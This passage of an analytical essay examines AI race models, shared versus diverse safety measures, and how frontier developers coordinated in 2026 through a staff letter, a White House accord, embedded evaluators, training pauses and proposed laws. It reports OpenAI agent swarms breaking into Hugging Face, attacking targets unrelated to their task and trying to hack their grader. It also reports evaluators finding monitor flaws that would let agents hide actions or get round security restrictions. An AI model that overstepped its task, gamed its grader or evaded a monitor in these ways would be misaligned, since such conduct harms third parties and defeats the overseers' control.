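and unrestrained racing stops being an equilibrium once $\lambda$ is above $(1 - g)\alpha$. With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, these limits are 0.5 and 1, so both racing and restraint are possible at a hazard of 0.6. If safety research advances faster and $g$ rises to 0.75, the limits fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. The safe speed is now closer to full speed, so racing offers less extra profit.

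Safety work thus encourages restraint if it lets developers advance faster without danger, but encourages racing if it makes going too fast less dangerous. Restraint also depends on developers recognising the danger. If the hazard is 0.8 and $g$ is 0.5, both firms would gain from keeping to the safe speed. But if both wrongly believe the hazard is 0.4, restraint cannot last, because each expects to do better by racing.

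### When nobody knows how well safety work pays

Recent race models still often treat the benefits of safety work as known. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, takes as given the speed at which the two players learn to make AI safe, and assumes it is the same for both.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the adoption of a new technology whose harms are uncertain. In the model, society can learn about the risks over time, and the best course is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

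An invented example shows how this can happen. A technology brings a benefit of 1 this year and $G$ next year, but there is a 20 percent chance that it is harmful. Society will learn whether it is harmful after a year, even without using it. If the technology is harmful and society has used it by then, society suffers permanent damage of $3G$. Using it this year therefore gains 1 and causes average damage of $0.6G$, which is worthwhile if $G$ is 1.5 but not if it is 2. Faster growth increases the expected damage without increasing what society gives up by waiting.

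Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies do not adopt the technology at the best pace if they ignore some of the harm it does to others. A single rule for every sector helps but is generally not enough, which supports tailoring policy when sectors differ.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, more directly addresses a safety measure whose effect is unknown. A regulator wants to promise that the risk of catastrophe will stay below about 1 percent a month, and that development will finish at most 12 months later than it would at full speed, so that a foreign rival cannot catch up. It has to choose the rules before it knows how productive safety research is.

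Without protection, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. In Gan's main scenario, this takes at least 17.2 months, even if the lab uses all its computing power for safety. Full-speed development takes 18 months, which puts the deadline at 30 months. If safety research is only half as productive as in the main scenario, the minimum rises to 34.4 months, and the regulator must break one of its promises. It can keep both only if research is at least 57 percent as productive as in the main scenario, and in practice somewhat more, because the lab also needs computing power for development.

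Gan proposes that the lab do safety research first and then repeat its normal development path. The lab's computing power doubles every six months, so if it starts a year late, it can develop at the normal speed with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This plan keeps both promises if safety research is about 21 percent more productive than the theoretical minimum. At that level of productivity, one version of the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. If the regulator knew that research was as productive as in the main scenario, customers would lose only 4.1 percent under a different version. Better evidence about a safety measure is therefore valuable even if it does not improve the measure.

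The form of an agreement determines which outcome stays uncertain. If developers agree to spend fixed shares of computing power on safety and development, they know when each system will arrive but not how dangerous it will be. A risk ceiling limits the danger but leaves the length of development uncertain. It also requires someone to measure the risk, which is harder than measuring computing power.

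Gan's model of uncertain safety research has only one lab and represents competition as a fixed deadline. His race model has several labs, but they know how productive safety research is. Developers face both competition and uncertainty about safety research, and might react to each other differently if they disagreed about how well it works.

### One common measure or three different ones

An agreement on safety measures can also change how likely developers are to fail together. Suppose three developers each use a measure that fails with probability 0.3. If they use different measures and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is $1 - 0.7^3 = 0.657$, and the chance that all three fail is $0.3^3 = 0.027$. If they all use the same measure and it either works everywhere or fails everywhere, both chances are 0.3.

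| Arrangement | At least one fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Different measures, independent failures | 0.657 | 0.027 |
| Half independent, half common | 0.479 | 0.164 |
| One measure, fails everywhere at once | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The average number of failures is 0.9 in every row, so the choice depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If any single failure is disastrous, as in Gan's race model, the common measure is better because it lowers the chance of disaster from 0.657 to 0.3. This would apply to a safeguard that keeps a system from escaping its developer's control, if one escaped system could threaten everyone.

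If one success is enough to protect everyone, the common measure is worse, because it raises the chance of disaster from 0.027 to 0.3. One success could be enough when the measure is a test for a danger that all three developers' systems share. If one developer's test finds the danger and that developer warns the others, all three can act in time.

Many cases lie in between. Suppose the harm is 1 if one or two measures fail and $1 + D$ if all three fail, perhaps because no developer has a safe system left to help with the recovery. The expected harm is $0.657 + 0.027D$ with different measures and $0.3 + 0.3D$ with a common one, so the common measure is better if $D$ is below about 1.3.

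The middle row of the table describes measures that look different but share some weaknesses. Half the time one hidden cause decides whether all three fail, and otherwise they fail independently. Developers who hire from the same universities and read the same research may be closer to this row than to the first. The same measure could also fail independently at different developers if their systems are different enough.

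A common measure also has the disadvantage that developers can't compare it with alternatives. Suppose there are three measures, and each is equally likely to fail 10 percent or 50 percent of the time, so its expected failure rate is 30 percent. After one round, developers know the failure rate of every measure they have used. If they tried all three, they can switch to the best one for the next round, and its expected failure rate is 15 percent. If they all used the same measure, they keep it when it fails 10 percent of the time and otherwise try a new one, so the expected rate in the next round is 20 percent.

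This difference of 5 percentage points does not justify using different measures if any failure is disastrous, since trying all three at once raises the chance of disaster in the first round by almost 36 points. Developers with a common measure could also try the alternatives one after another, which in this example lowers their expected failure rate to 15 percent by the third round. But this works only if their systems stay much the same. If failures become rarer after every developer switches to a new measure and a new generation of models in the same year, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

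Developers can avoid much of this trade-off by comparing measures in contained tests on copies of the same model before they release it. This follows Callander and Harstad's order, in which experiments come before the common policy. An agreement could fix the measure developers use in released systems while requiring each developer to keep testing a different alternative.

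## What AI developers have coordinated on, and what is known about its effects

By early December 2026, the leading American frontier developers had signed one short, voluntary document on how they control their models. Otherwise they had mostly acted separately, though they sometimes copied one another. Outside reviewers have found faults in particular safeguards, but there is very little evidence on whether any of these steps made a serious accident less likely.

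### From a staff letter to a White House accord

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, since competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for the slowdown itself, and the letter did not bind their employers. In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the race seemed to have paused, but that the companies had no formal agreement to pause or slow down.

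Over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, urged every developer to act as if this had happened to it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He also argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors.

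He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on 12 September, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised the same for his company that day.

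On 29 September leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee these measures. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories chose no common auditor or test method, though they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

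Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed further measures on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law on frontier AI, while OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The proposals differ mainly in who would decide, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Anthropic wants a law, and OpenAI wants an agreement among developers. Neither the law nor the agreement existed in early December. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reported that eleven weeks had passed since Amodei's first essay without new laws or real enforcement.

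### Joint promises and parallel ones

| Measure | Who acted | Joint or separate | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter on pacing | 1,171 employees | Joint request that binds no company | No new law |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Separate promises, the second matching the first | METR works inside Anthropic; OpenAI has signed with four evaluators |
| White House accord | Six companies | Joint and voluntary | No common auditor or test method |
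| Pauses in training | OpenAI, then Anthropic | Separate | Anthropic's delay lasts until January or later |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve the next | Anthropic | Separate | On trial |
| Call for stronger encryption | Eight companies and the US government | Joint advice to others | Recently published |

The accord may not count as coordination in Frankel's strict sense, because the signatories might have done the same things alone. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to admit outside evaluators before they signed it. The signatories also called the controls critical "regardless of whether this is required of companies" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The accord could still change what companies do if it commits some that had promised nothing. If Google, Meta and xAI let in outside evaluators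 on terms like Anthropic's, that would be good evidence of such a change.

The companies have reasons to act in parallel instead of together. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Developers also disagree about method. Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would struggle to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

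Companies that act in parallel have little assurance about what the others are doing. OpenAI says in its November statement, described in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. This puts it in the position of the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, which may keep racing because neither can tell soon enough whether the other has stopped.

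Joint action has been easier on a narrow technical question. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle joined the US government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption that should withstand quantum computers. This fits Eichengreen's view that governments agree most easily on questions they can leave to experts. Joining also puts the eight companies at little disadvantage in their race with one another, since none has to hold back a model.

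### What outside evaluators have found

The best evidence on any of these measures comes from a small trial. From 21 July to 11 August, two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to OpenAI to examine how it monitors its agents. They found several new weaknesses, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents get round security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions. OpenAI told the researchers it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it had in use, but the researchers did not check the fixes.

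The trial shows that outsiders can find faults that a developer has not fixed. Nobody has published a comparison of incidents before and after the repairs, so we can't tell how much safer OpenAI's agents became. Even with a comparison, the effect of the repairs would be hard to separate from that of the monitor, which OpenAI was expanding at the same time.

The direct benefit went to OpenAI, so it is an own effect. The spillover depends on how much other developers learn. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. Another developer may not be able to tell from the summary whether its own monitor has the same weakness. A fuller summary might also have helped attackers.

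Anthropic's arrangement is more open. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly object to. Other evaluators work under more restrictive terms. SecureBio, which reviews Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

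OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it would work with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo describes its part in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six of its staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control over themselves or their successors. They will investigate whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may tell the public about the limits of its work.

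NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but thinks the programme falls short of that promise. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. If he is right, the accord gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet than the one it had set for itself. A joint commitment can weaken a measure in this way when it is vaguer than what a party has already promised on its own.

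Both companies choose their own evaluators, so experts cited by Reuters doubt the evaluators' independence. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank doesn't pick its supervisor. A company could also end the arrangement if it disliked the findings. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can compare them, which neither company can do itself. But a danger that METR doesn't know how to look for could go unnoticed at both.

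Some evidence suggests that developers already share weaknesses. Amodei writes that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of such admissions after OpenAI's. Similar failures at several companies suggest a common cause, such as similar training methods. If so, the risks at different developers are not fully independent. But the timing of the admissions is poor evidence for a common cause, because one company's disclosure may prompt others to search their records and disclose what they find. Developers in general can also rely less than before on a model's written reasoning to find out what it is doing.

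### Pauses by single companies

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. It says the pause had a "real competitive cost", but it has not shown how much safer its models became. The pause was temporary, and by early December Mowshowitz was reviewing a newer OpenAI model, GPT 6.2 Astra.

Anthropic has changed its policy more than once. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This made pausing depend on how close its rivals were, and weakened the promise when competitors are close together, which is when the race models predict the most danger.

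In November, however, Anthropic announced a delay that did not depend on its rivals' actions. It postponed the start of its next model's pre-training from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants to protect the model's weights better and align the model's behaviour more closely with human values. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, more than 100 other employees are following, and the company has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

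These figures measure effort, not how much harder it has become to steal the weights or how much better the next model will behave. Anthropic might also have done some of this work without a delay. To estimate the delay's effect, it would have to publish results from the same security and behaviour tests before and after the delay, and say which improvements needed the additional time.

Outsiders cannot easily confirm that there was a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. It also points out that the company released new models on 9 November, so the delay did not interrupt its sales. But it found a partial check in a document Anthropic filed on 26 October before selling shares. The document mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement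 there would carry legal risk. METR's staff could provide a better check if their access includes the training schedule.

Amodei thinks such steps also influence other companies, and calls this a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says these companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is consistent with his account, but both companies had also just seen the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI then delivered less than it promised.

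Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that there is another spillover. To lead the race to the top, a company has to race toward superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and this makes others race as well. He believes the safety standard at the top is inadequate and so does not justify the added racing. He and Amodei therefore disagree about whether Anthropic's success helps or harms the rest of the world on balance. Counting the safety practices that rivals have copied cannot settle this, because the count leaves out how much competition from Anthropic sped up their AI development.

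### What a slowdown would do

Amodei expects a slowdown to give researchers time to learn how to control AI. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project that it would take many years to make the risk very small.

These claims can both be true. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, and each month of research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk. A year of delay lowers the chance to 22 percent and two years lower it to 12 percent, but reaching 1 percent takes six years. If research removes 15 percent of the remaining risk each month, two years are enough to reach 1 percent. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much risk to accept and partly about how productive safety research is. The example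 leaves out the danger from existing systems during the delay, which Gan's model includes.

Delay also gives governments and the public more time, which *Pacing the Frontier* sought for stronger oversight, but they might not use it. The US passed no new law in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, though that is a short time for legislation.

Researchers may learn little from a slowdown that comes too early. Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 for this reason, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways. He compares studying them for these dangers to learning human psychology from bacteria, and thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models. The same reasoning can count against a long halt now. Researchers could keep studying existing models during a halt, but they would not see any dangerous behaviour that appears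 only in stronger ones. This is a reason to slow down rather than stop, provided the stronger models are safe enough to study.

Many people also expect that if some developers slow down, others will overtake them. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that models with openly released weights trail the frontier by about four months. If the leaders stop for six months while the developers of these models continue at full speed, the followers draw level after four months and finish two months ahead. More generally, let the lead be $\ell$ months and the slowdown $p$ months long, and let $g$ and $f$ be the fractions of their normal pace that leaders and followers maintain. The lead afterwards is

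$$\ell - (f - g)p$$

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites the research organisation Epoch for a longer lag in Chinese models, of about seven months. The table shows a six-month slowdown starting from each lag.

| Leaders' pace | Followers' pace | Lead afterwards, from 4 months | Lead afterwards, from 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | −2 | 1 |
| Stopped | Half | 1 | 4 |
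| Half | Full | 1 | 4 |
| Half | Three quarters | 2.5 | 5.5 |

The first row assumes that followers need nothing from the leaders. At the other extreme, suppose they progress only by copying models that the leaders have released. With a four-month lag, they would keep up their pace for four months, then draw level and stop without taking the lead, because they would have nothing left to copy.

Real followers are somewhere in between. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. They gain partly through *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a better one. They can also wait for training data to become cheaper and use methods that American companies have already shown to work. By these estimates, following removes about half of the lead that China's shortage of computing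 power would otherwise give the United States. The figures are uncertain because there is little direct evidence on how much distillation helps.

The leaders could also slow down by using less computing power. ChinaTalk reports that the top American developers have about 16 times as much as Chinese ones, which should produce a lead of about 13 months without distillation. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months if they all add the same amount. If American developers gave up half of their computing power, they would lose about 3.25 months of their lead. If distillation still saved their competitors 6.5 months, the remaining lead would be about 3.25 months, and giving up three quarters would leave no lead. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions of this kind would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

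Holding back finished models, by contrast, leaves followers with fewer new models to learn from, and the true gap may stay the same or even grow. But capabilities continue to advance inside the companies, where some of the danger already is. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test. Axios reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones.

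Followers may also fall further behind without any slowdown. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect from its models by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards keep working, evidence from past years will overstate how well followers can keep up. But ChinaTalk notes that in coding, followers can still learn from a model's actions when its reasoning is hidden. A slowdown could therefore affect the lead more in some fields than in others.

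Another worry is that progress builds up during a slowdown and then arrives suddenly. Suppose a developer stops training for six months but keeps building data centres and doubles its computing power. When it resumes, it can train a much larger model at once. If half of normal progress comes from added computing power, the developer quickly recovers about three of the six months, and researchers miss the chance to test models of intermediate size. Research progress can build up too. Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments during its delay, and Amodei acknowledges that these will make up part of the lost time. An agreement could limit this effect by also capping the size of the first training runs after a pause.

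### Support for different reasons

Amodei and Lifland both support pacing, but Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the world would lose AI's benefits. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. He would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind. Lifland could therefore see a six-month pause as a first step toward a deal, while Amodei could see it as a harmful concession.

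Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, give another reason. They argue that even an AI that shares human values could escape human control if it became much more intelligent than people. Safety research of the kind Amodei wants would not be enough to remove this danger, so they want society to decide how much more intelligent than people AI may become.

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* also gave different reasons for signing. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies and governments to know that others also saw a possible need for coordination, and he hoped developers would begin without waiting for the government. Dawn Song pointed to tests in which AI agents found and exploited faults in real software. Laura Weidinger worried that a race without assurances on governance and safety leaves little room to choose deliberately how AI enters society.

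These people may support the letter for incompatible reasons, but that matters less for the letter than it would for a pause. They could all use a reliable way to slow AI development, even if at different times, and developing one does not oblige anyone to slow down. They would disagree once they had to choose a speed. Someone who wants a year for research would want to end the slowdown just when someone who wants a treaty with China thinks it is beginning to work.

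Supporters of a slowdown may also share an error, since most of them assume that more time makes AI safer. Even a slowdown that everyone agreed to could improve safety less than they expected if developers spent the time on stronger capabilities, or if the most important lessons came only from models they had not yet trained.

### Measures that produce evidence or are easy to undo

When a policy's effects are unknown, there is a case for starting with measures that produce evidence or that the parties can easily drop. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo meets both conditions, because it produces public reports and ends after four months. A developer can also easily end a delay to a model's release, although it may not recover the lead it gave up. Publishing a model's weights, however, is irreversible.

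Incident reports would give developers evidence of how well safeguards work in practice. Amodei wants a law that makes companies publish serious incidents, and the United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting them to each other. But reports can be used against the sender. California is suing OpenAI, and its attorney general cites 80 incidents as evidence that the company lost control of its systems. The risk of such a suit gives companies a reason to prevent incidents, but also to interpret "serious" narrowly when deciding what to report. Outside evaluators with access to internal records could check whether companies do this.

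Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, required by law, that a government agency could extend, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

A 90-day wait matters more as AI speeds up its own development. If a company normally needs six months to build each new generation, the wait extends the cycle to about nine months, making it 50% longer. If AI could build a successor in one month, the wait would extend the cycle to about four months, making it four times as long. These estimates assume that the company makes no progress during the wait, but in practice it could keep working with its previous model, so the real delay would be shorter.

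Companies could also evade the rule. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research, which may use the new model at once, and what counts as capabilities research. Much work is both, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably. Amodei's legal version applies to large increases in capability, so a company might split one large improvement into several small ones. An evaluator could watch for this, but the agreement would have to define the permitted research and cover the total improvement over time.

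Other agreements would take effect only when testing reveals a warning sign. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes an early design of this kind. In this design, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers pause related work when they learn of the failure. They study the problem, add safeguards, and resume after meeting agreed safety thresholds. In one version, a single auditor tests all the developers' models, which makes the results comparable. Alaga and Schuett also noted that developers might break competition law by agreeing to pause.

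A trigger avoids the cost of a pause while no danger is visible. It depends, however, on a test that detects danger in time, and it gives developers a reason not to look too hard. OpenAI proposes basing thresholds partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th word before seeing it, its perplexity over $N$ words is

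$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts words, and lower numbers mean better prediction. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 25 percent has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives 50 percent has a perplexity of 2. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has begun to publish its own figures, even though they are commercially sensitive.

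Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a trigger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on perplexity while its models became much more capable. Diario TI adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code, and that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. OpenAI would also use other evaluations, and wants the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. That criterion is more closely related to the danger than perplexity is, but developers still need a common way to measure it.

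If Congress made any of these measures law, it would be harder to abandon, and the cost would fall unevenly across companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones cannot. Amodei's proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which addresses part of the objection. But some safety advocates also worry about small models, since people can download them and remove their safeguards, and a rule that exempts small developers would not cover these models.

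Amodei also wants the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. States could then try different rules, though developers that sell nationally might follow the strictest one everywhere, which would leave nothing to compare it with. Amodei would keep existing liability for companies that fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new rules.
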